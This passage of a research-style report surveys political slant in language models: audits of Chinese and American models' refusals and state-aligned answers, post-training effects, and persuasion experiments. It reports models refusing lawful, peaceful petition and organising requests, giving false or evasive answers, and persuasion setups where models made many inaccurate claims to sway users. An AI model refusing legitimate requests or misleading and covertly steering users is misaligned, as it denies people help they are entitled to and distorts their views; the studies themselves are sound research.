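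The original Nvidia model gave "Taiwan is part of the PRC" a probability of 0.91 in simplified characters but 0.06 in traditional ones. On a scale from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's, it scored 0.05 overall in simplified and 0.58 in traditional. Removing the refusals changed its scores by at most 0.06. Adjusting the model's internal activity also did little to close the gap between the two scripts. All the models were heavily compressed, so full versions might behave differently. But the result fits the earlier finding that American models have also picked up Chinese state framing from their training text.

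Arete-27B is some evidence against the idea that slant is especially hard to remove. Once Nous Research had defined the slant it wanted to remove and collected suitable examples, a small amount of fine-tuning was enough, at least in English. The company didn't publish results in Chinese, the language in which R1 1776 did badly. Nous Research describes its aim as reinforcing "Western values", and its test checks for slant in only one direction, so a model that repeated every claim of the American government could get a perfect propaganda score.

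Finding the slant may therefore be harder than changing it. Suppose a fair model calls Karsa "Orvian" in half of its answers and Orvia's model does so in 60 per cent. A tester would need nearly 400 answers from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and would already have to suspect that word. By contrast, a few questions will reveal that a model refuses nine out of ten questions about Karsa.

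Researchers can sometimes find a slant without knowing which words to count. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that searches for differences between models' internal activity. The method found patterns associated with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. However, it may miss a slant shared by the models it compares, and researchers still have to interpret each pattern.

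Some effects may not show up in a political test. Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service for different clients. Standard attacks worked on 70 per cent of the services it wrote for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial. The company can't tell whether anyone intended the effect. After retraining, that gap was no longer statistically significant, but another comparison still showed a difference between the American contractor and a neutral client.

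### National models built on Qwen or Llama

More than half of the national models whose origins are known build on someone else's model. The experiments above didn't include such models, but the results suggest what their developers should check.

A project that starts from a finished Qwen assistant may inherit its refusals. Retraining can probably remove most of them, but refusals removed in one language may remain in another. A Kazakh project, for example, should test its model in Kazakh, Russian and Chinese. Given what happened to R1 1776, it should also test the compressed copy that schools or ministries will run.

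National archives will fill only some of the gaps. Kazakh text would teach the model about Kazakh history but might contain little about Taiwan or Hong Kong. If Qwen's developers had filtered out foreign reporting on those places, the Kazakh project would have to add that reporting deliberately.

Developers who choose Llama avoid a Chinese company's refusals but still inherit the framing in Meta's training text. Training the model on a few thousand example answers could give it a national position on well-known disputes while leaving its descriptions of religion, family or history largely American. Continued pretraining should change more of the model's outlook because it can use far more text. Latam-GPT's developers used thousands of times as much text as Nous Research did.

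Using a Chinese model as a teacher may carry less risk than building on one. Fortune (2025) found that a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers would discuss the Tiananmen massacre when R1's online service would not. cgorlla reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that an American model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers to finance tasks kept its original political behaviour. These are small tests by a magazine and a company, and the Kyoto-led experiments found that political leanings can pass from teacher to student through unrelated tasks. A project that uses a teacher should therefore still test for this.

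A ministry should repeat its tests whenever someone retrains the model for a new use. A pupil who opens a school app gets the version the ministry installed, even if a corrected copy is available on Hugging Face.

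## Comparisons of released models on political questions

Researchers can also ask released models political questions. These audits measure the answers people actually get, but several things could make a Chinese model's answers differ from an American one's. The models differ in their training text, their example answers and the laws their developers work under.

### Refusals and false answers

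*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, compared nine models' answers to 145 questions about Chinese politics. The subjects came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the government had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Thirty of the questions were on less sensitive subjects, which people in China can look up on Baidu, a censored search engine.

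Most models were asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models, all versions of GPT or Llama 2, refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts entirely. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek missed the key facts in about 22 per cent of its responses. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, two of the four Chinese models, missed them in about 8 per cent, similar to the GPT models' 6 to 10 per cent. But if the totals include refusals, BaiChuan's 8 per cent amounts to about 21 per cent of the questions it answered.

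Some of the false answers disputed the question. One model replied that no official information in China showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. Others left out the main point; one account of internet regulation never mentioned the Great Firewall. A few were invented. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A weak model might invent such details about anyone it had little information about, so inventions are poorer evidence of censorship than refusals.

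On the 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was much smaller. This is good evidence that the Chinese models weren't just less capable or more cautious about everything. It is weaker evidence that gaps in the training text didn't cause the refusals, because a subject that people can look up on Baidu probably also has plenty of text on the Chinese web. Pan and Xu's keywords for identifying refusals also included "I do not know", which could be an honest answer.

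Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and the other two, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, date from 2025. Newer tests, some of them better designed, still find high refusal rates in Chinese models.

### Changing only the country

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, by Liu, Yu, Wu and Shi, tested ten models in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. In a comparison of four American and four Chinese models, the gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for equally harmful non-political ones.

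The difference between the two groups is weak evidence of political censorship. About a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models, removed the difference. Asking more questions wouldn't solve this problem, because the comparison would still include only eight models.

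The team got much clearer results when they kept the model the same and changed one feature of a request. They wrote 72 requests, as if from an ordinary citizen, about 18 policy topics such as pensions and election procedures. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of two cities and a government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Models | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about an invented place |
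|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request was about Chinese cities, it declined to help and recommended official channels.

This design uses each model as its own control. Kimi's training, size and general caution are the same whichever city the user names, so they can't explain why it treats the two petitions differently. The difference must come from how the model, or a filter on its service, responds to China as a subject. The experiment doesn't show who caused that response or why.

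The team also varied what the citizen wanted to do. Some requests only expressed or researched an opinion, while others involved organising people. All the activities were lawful and peaceful. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates:

| Citizen's position | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

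Asking for help organising people raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points on average, and opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused to help organise the government's supporters more often than they refused to help criticise the government. This resembles earlier findings that Chinese social media censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. For non-political activities, such as a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 points.

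The models also refused many requests for political criticism, but apparently not because they mistook it for organising. When asked to classify the requests, three of the four models correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused some of the classification questions.

The American models also refused more requests about China, although Chinese law doesn't bind their developers. One possible reason is the risk to the user, who could go to prison for organising a protest in Beijing. The same risk might explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, though it fits less well with their refusals to help the government's supporters.

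The effect for organising was similar when the experiment was repeated in Chinese, at 29 points, but the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country fell from about 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, for instance by directing the user to official channels without openly refusing. They deflected in 23 per cent of their answers to political requests in Chinese and 2 per cent in English.

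### Answers that change the subject

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested models on requests for help, while the CEIAS study tested them on requests for information. In April 2026, the CEIAS study asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from food to human rights. Claude then scored how far each answer drifted from the country in question towards China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

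The table shows how often content about China substantially displaced the answer on the ten most affected subjects, leaving out the questions about Taiwan.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

The subject of the question mattered more than the country's relations with China, which made little difference. Training a model to give approved answers about human rights in China could therefore also make it less useful for questions about human rights in Estonia.

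On average, Qwen looks the least affected by language, but it seems to treat Taiwan more strictly than other subjects. Its answers to questions about Taiwan failed 97.5 per cent of the time. When asked about Taiwanese food, Qwen began by calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, and people didn't score the answers blind. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies, some of which may add their own system prompts, so someone running the downloaded weights could get different results. The scoring misses other kinds of slant, since an unfair attack on the United States would score zero unless it used Beijing's framing.

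### American and European models on the same test

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues gave 19 models from every region the same task. The study covers 3,991 political figures and uses whichever of the six official UN languages each model supports.

The team asked a model to describe a person, for example with the prompt "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, it showed the same model that description and asked how positively the writer probably viewed the person. Asking for a description is closer to ordinary use than asking for an opinion. But because each model grades its own text, a difference between two models could come from the grading as well as the writing. Having one model or one group of people grade all the descriptions would avoid this problem.

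Both origin and language affected the ratings. Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models rated people associated with support for China higher when answering in Chinese. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much higher. That comparison changes origin and language together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

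Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to sustainability and disadvantaged groups than Baidu's model was. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings may have changed.

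The country label is even less informative for a model adapted from another model. The study counts Silma as Saudi, but its developers built it on Google's Gemma. Silma was at the conservative end of the study's main scale, far from Google's Gemini. Language may explain part of that distance, since answers in Arabic tended towards the conservative end whichever model gave them.

The study doesn't identify a neutral model. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that co-author Tijl De Bie thinks neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". This is a fair objection to a test that scores politicians, but some tests don't need a neutral worldview. They can check whether a model helps equally with matching petitions for and against a policy, or whether it gives the correct date of a massacre.

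### Official evaluations

In September 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. In a later test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. Its rate in Chinese was about the same as that of one version of DeepSeek-R1.

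These results agree with the academic studies, but CAISI has an interest in the outcome. In its announcement of the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the work a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". The test, like Nous Research's, also checks for only one government's claims. A fairer version would add false claims by other governments, such as the American claim in 2003 that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons, and score every model on all of them.

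CAISI published no political results in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) or in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), so we can't use its tests to tell whether Chinese models have become more or less slanted since Kimi K2 Thinking.

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency has also tested Chinese models. Its report, *Guided Intelligence*, found that developers who built on these models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's guidance of public opinion. Companies that have retrained Qwen report more success, though mostly on their own tests.

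### Before and after post-training

When a developer publishes both a base model and the finished assistant, an auditor can compare them. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs of open-weight models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models invented incidents between two real countries, such as one country shooting down the other's military aircraft after it entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably.

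Each kind of incident had versions with the countries' roles reversed, and the team also swapped the order of the countries' names. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually answered the two questions consistently. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of favouring China, so 0 means no preference.

Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model, which is close to neutral. After post-training it scored +2.91, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The effect was strongest when China's opponent was a rich democracy. Qwen scored +4.39 against Japan, compared with +1.11 against Venezuela.

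Llama, Gemma and the French model Mistral moved the other way, becoming less favourable to China after post-training. Two more Chinese models, Baichuan and GLM, moved towards China but ended up close to neutral, while another, Yi, moved slightly away. Six of the seven models moved towards their developer's side. With only seven models, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. The size of the movements is somewhat stronger evidence, but much of that evidence comes from Qwen.

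The evidence that Mistral, a French company, built a French point of view into its model is less clear. The model's score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, but Gemma, an American model, scored higher in French, at +0.57. Mistral's English score is also unreliable, because the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9 per cent.

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Their conclusion is convincing for Qwen's large change on this test but too strong as a general claim because, as they acknowledge, a base model may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Their figures also suggest some influence from pretraining. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If the direction were random, all seven would agree only about one time in 64.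 However, the Chinese translations imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which might also have shifted the answers.

### How origin and language can both matter

Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models refused far more often than the others, and that switching between Chinese and English made a smaller difference. They infer that Chinese companies probably restrict their models deliberately to comply with the law. Waight and colleagues found that American models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese, which suggests that the difference comes from the training text. These findings are compatible because Pan and Xu mainly count refusals, while Waight and colleagues compare the content of answers.

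The invented figures below show how this can happen. An Orvian company and a Telandic company each release a model, and an auditor asks both models about the Karsa valley in both languages.

| Model | Language of the question | Refusals | Answers calling Karsa Orvian, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orvian | Orvian | 45% | 80% |
| Orvian | Telandic | 40% | 45% |
| Telandic | Orvian | 2% | 70% |
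| Telandic | Telandic | 1% | 30% |

A model's origin changes its refusal rate by about 40 points, while the language of the question changes it by at most 5. In the content of the answers, language makes a difference of 35 to 40 points and origin only 10 to 15. Origin affects refusals because the Orvian company trained its model to avoid the subject, which the model recognises in either language. Language affects the answers because both companies also trained on Orvian web pages, which mostly call the valley Orvian.

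Other studies support this explanation. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, used a classifier to distinguish text that had passed Chinese censorship from text that hadn't, and found signs of bias from censored text in every model they tested. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found differences between the models and between the languages.

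StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an audit of DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine. The English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of the Russian ones endorsed the Kremlin's claims or added misleading details. China's rules don't obviously explain these answers, and a Chinese company has little reason to train its model to support the Kremlin only in Russian, so Russian training text is the likelier cause. However, the audit used only seven questions.

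Both refusals and slanted answers can come from either pretraining or post-training. Post-training changed which country Qwen favoured, and three of the four models in the CEIAS test inserted far more official language in Mandarin. Chinese developers probably do most of their compliance training and testing in Chinese, which could make the effects of that training stronger in Chinese. If a Chinese model answers differently in different languages, either stage could therefore be the cause. In an American model, pretraining text is a better explanation for such a difference, since the developer has no obvious reason to reward answers that favour Beijing.

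Pan and Xu's inference is therefore more persuasive for refusals than for false answers. They warn that their study can't show that regulation caused either. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested that was released before the 2023 rules took effect, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. This fits their explanation, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also account for the difference.

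### What an auditor can learn from the weights

If a Telandic newspaper downloads the weights of Orvia's model and runs them on its own computers, its results might differ from those of Orvia's own service. CAISI gave a similar warning when it tested GLM-5.2 this way. The newspaper would need to test the service too if it wants to know what ordinary users see.

The newspaper could ask for help with a petition about Karsa, then make the same request about a similar valley elsewhere. It should use several wordings and both languages, repeat each question, count evasions as well as refusals, and avoid revealing its own politics. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that all 21 models tested by Brazilian researchers adjusted their answers to the user's leaning. A question written by an angry Telander might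 therefore get a more Telandic answer than most people would see.

If the finished model sometimes describes the 1974 ruling correctly, Orvia can't have removed every trace of it from the training text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Qwen3 models occasionally give correct answers about events they usually misrepresent.

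A published base model would help the newspaper work out when the change happened. If the base model describes the ruling and the assistant refuses to, the refusal probably came from post-training. But a developer may have already trained a model it calls a base on example conversations. Bladon and Bent suspect this of GLM 4, whose base model had much stronger national preferences than the other six.

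None of these tests can establish intent. The ministry might have ordered the refusals, or the company's lawyers might have been overcautious. A contractor might have reused a safety dataset that labels every border dispute as dangerous, or the model might have learned from another model that already refused. If Orvia's model discusses ten similar disputes but refuses to discuss Karsa, an accident is much less likely, though the newspaper still wouldn't know who made the decision.

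Access to the training data would allow much better tests. The newspaper could compare the pretraining text with a public web archive to see whether pages about the ruling were missing. It could also search the preference pairs. If it found 5,000 pairs that rejected two-sided answers about Karsa and none about other disputes, that would be strong evidence that someone had targeted the subject. It could then test whether those pairs caused the refusals by repeating the post-training without them.

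To find out what the company intended, the newspaper would need the company's filtering rules, instructions to raters and correspondence with the ministry. The dataset alone wouldn't be enough, because a model can pick up a political leaning from a teacher model's innocent-looking answers to unrelated questions, and incriminating data might still have come from an outside supplier.

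## Experiments on how slanted models change people's views

A slanted answer works as propaganda only if it changes what people think. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to models with different leanings and comparing their views afterwards. Audits of released models can't test this because they examine only the models' answers.

Some of these experiments test open persuasion, in which a model argues for a position and the user can tell. Others test quiet slant, in which a model's answers to ordinary questions favor one side and the user may not notice. For example, a chatbot run by Orvia's embassy to convince foreigners that Karsa is Orvian would be open persuasion, while a homework app that called the valley Orvian whenever it came up would be quiet slant. Selecting a model's training text or preference pairs mostly produces quiet slant, but the largest experiments test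 open persuasion.

### Slant in answers to ordinary questions

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of undisclosed political slant on 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The team told participants only that they would be using AI language models. Each person got a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The slant came from hidden instructions rather than training.

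In the first task, people used the model to learn about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four in five began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6 per cent asked for the model's opinion. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative model still reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with the neutral model.

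The liberal model had no detectable extra effect on those subjects, because the neutral model had already moved people in a liberal direction. So an answer that seems neutral can still change opinions.

In the second task, people acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They discussed their budget with the model and then submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model leaned against their own party.

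| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These figures include any changes that people would have made after talking to a neutral model. Compared with the neutral group, four of the eight changes were statistically significant: education and veterans for Democrats, and education and public safety for Republicans.

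The three versions used mostly the same persuasion techniques but stressed different things. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents, with few factual errors in either.

About 54 per cent of the people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased. The team found no sign that this protected them, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest protection. The recognition rate also suggests that the slant was fairly obvious. A subtler slant would be harder to notice but might change people's views less.

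People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in one comparison, and two others showed weaker signs of this. Fisher and colleagues suggest that AI education may work better than relying only on changes to the models. This suggestion goes well beyond the evidence, since people who know about AI may differ from others in many ways, and a few positive results among many comparisons could be due to chance.

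### Writing assistants

A slanted model can also influence people while they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected both their posts and their answers to a later survey.

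Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). As participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, an AI assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Participants' views moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured, and most participants didn't notice the bias. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

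The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* that opinions shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale's length, a large shift for a few suggested phrases.

The team also warned some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, neither warning prevented the shift. This is better evidence about warnings than Fisher and colleagues' comparison, because the researchers controlled who received one. It counts against any policy that relies on a label saying a model may be biased.

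The suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments, perhaps because people tend to believe what they have written themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, since Particle.news reports that even people who didn't accept the suggestions shifted their views.

### News summaries and headlines

News summaries could spread subtle slant to people who never ask a chatbot about politics. However, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI tools' summaries of articles from 15 outlets were consistently less politically biased than the originals. The audit did not measure how the summaries affected readers.

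*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested readers' reactions to strongly partisan headlines before and after a language model had made them more neutral. The neutral wording made conservatives more receptive and caused no backlash among liberals. The experiment used a small set of headlines and didn't test the reverse case, such as liberals reading headlines from Fox News. It shows that a language model can change how people receive a story by rewording its headline, and a developer could presumably use the same ability to add slant.

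### Models that argue openly

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe three experiments on open persuasion, which involved 76,977 British adults and covered 707 issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that the team had told to persuade them, and then rated the statement again.

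The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group. Among people who disagreed at the start, the difference averaged 15.2 points. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

To make models more persuasive, the team trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with GPT-4o itself. A group with little computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot from downloaded weights, though this experiment also relied on a much larger model to choose the replies. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no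 detectable difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. A propagandist may therefore gain little from collecting personal data. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word text. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiment was larger and so better able to detect a difference, but its conversations also gave people more to read.

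### Elections and campaign adverts

People's choice of candidate is harder to change than their views on an issue. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the team told the chatbots to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge people's views. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

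Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved some people almost 4 points towards the candidate they had opposed. People who already agreed with the chatbot hardly moved. In a commentary in *Nature*, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai put the typical shift at 2 to 3 points, about a third of which remained after a month. The effects were similar in Canada and Poland.

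*AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) reports a separate experiment on a ballot measure, in which sceptics moved by nearly 15 points. People probably have firmer views about a famous politician than about an unfamiliar proposal. If so, a model should influence people's views on a little-known border dispute more than their views on a presidential election.

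*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign material in two experiments involving 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. These are changes in the share of people who supported the policy, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale.

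The video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the chatbot's advantage may come from having more time. A campaign can also show an advert to people who never asked for it, which is much harder with a long conversation. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

Chatbots also compare well with skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against ordinary people and elite debaters, including four world champions.

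### Persuasion and accuracy

Telling a model to use facts and evidence was the most effective instruction in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But it made the models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A language model rated the claims, and professional fact-checkers checked a sample of its ratings.

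The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. Under those conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conditions.

Falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the broader analysis, the team also found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

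Chen, Kalla and Le found that the instruction to use facts made little difference to persuasiveness overall, but made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

If a model can persuade people without falsehoods, checking its facts won't reveal all of its persuasive power. Orvia's model could give users only accurate facts about the roads and hospitals that Orvia built in Karsa and omit the 1974 ruling.

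### How many people ask AI about politics

A model can influence only the people who use it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 21 per cent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the 2026 midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a mid-October Pew survey of 5,273 adults, in which 8 per cent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections.

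Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap, since only the AP-NORC poll counted people who planned to use AI. The trend is also uncertain, because AP-NORC's 2023 poll asked yet another question. *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) reported that 14 per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the next presidential election.

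People can also encounter subtle slant when they ask chatbots about topics other than elections. About half of American adults use chatbots, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the most common uses were searching for information and doing work. Someone who asks for help with a history essay or a report on trade may get a slanted answer without thinking of the question as political.

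### A rough estimate for a whole country

Suppose a slanted model moves its users' views by 5 points on a 100-point scale, an illustrative figure between the 2 to 3 points in the candidate experiment and the 9.4 points on British political issues. If 21 per cent of adults use the model and nobody else changes their mind, the national average moves by 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 points. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

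| Assumption | Adults affected | Average shift among them | Shift in national average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC's figure | 21% | 5 points | 1.05 points |
| Pew's figure | 8% | 5 points | 0.40 points |
| AP-NORC's figure, with 40% of the effect left after a month | 21% | 2 points | 0.42 points |
| AP-NORC's figure, but only a quarter of these people use the slanted model | 5.25% | 5 points | 0.26 points |
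| Every chatbot user gets slanted answers | 50% | 5 points | 2.50 points |

When opinions shift, only people near the middle of the scale are likely to change their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 25 will probably vote the same way as before. A one-point shift in average opinion therefore doesn't mean that 1 per cent of voters change sides, though even a small number of switchers could matter in a close election.

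The basic estimate could be too high for several reasons:

- Some people who plan to use AI won't do so.
- A real user may ask one quick question instead of talking for nine minutes.
- People use different models, whose slants may cancel out.
- Many users already agree with the model, so they have less room to move.

It could also be too low:

- People may use the same model every day for years.
- They may repeat its claims to friends who don't use it.
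- A government could put its model into schools and public services, where it would reach far more than 21 per cent of people.

### How much the experiments tell us about ordinary life

Researchers usually pay people to take part in these experiments, and few people would otherwise spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they averaged seven. That suggests some interest, though it doesn't show that they would have started the conversation unpaid. People's reluctance to have such conversations seriously limits open persuasion, but it matters less for quiet slant, which reaches people when they ask for something else.

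In the two experiments with follow-ups, the effect faded, but between a third and two-fifths of it remained after a month. The fading weakens the case for a large lasting effect from one conversation, though a shift that fades within weeks could still affect a vote cast the next day. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, so their experiment can't show how long the effect of quiet slant lasts. It also can't show whether repeated use makes the effect build up or makes people stop paying attention.

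Outside an experiment, people also hear from newspapers, friends and political opponents. Those sources should weaken a model's influence on what people think of a famous politician or a long-debated issue such as abortion. They protect people less on obscure subjects, where the model's answer may be the only one a person reads, and even less where the government controls both the press and the model.

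People may also choose models that share their views, as many already do with newspapers. A conservative chatbot won't convert a conservative, and Lin and colleagues found little movement among people who already agreed. But agreement doesn't always prevent a shift. In Fisher and colleagues' first task, Democrats who used the liberal model became less supportive of conservative subjects than Democrats who used the neutral one. People also can't easily avoid a slant they don't notice, and pupils and civil servants may not be able to choose their model.

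## Whether differently shaped models erode shared facts

Persuasion experiments test one model with one user at a time. A larger fear is that many models with different slants would leave people without shared facts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that democracy, science and markets depend on shared knowledge, and that AI could erode it through many small decisions that each seem reasonable.

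Applied to national and partisan models, the fear rests on four claims:

- States and political groups build models with different leanings.
- People rely mainly on their own group's model.
- Those models disagree about facts as well as values.
- People on opposite sides of a dispute therefore lose the common ground they need to settle it.

There is good evidence that groups build differently shaped models. Evidence on who relies on them and how much the models' factual answers differ is patchy, and there is almost no evidence on whether they lead to a loss of common ground.

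### Who uses which model

Governments and companies build models with different leanings, and China's rules require it. But many national projects start from the same few American and Chinese models, so the resulting models may differ less than their names suggest.

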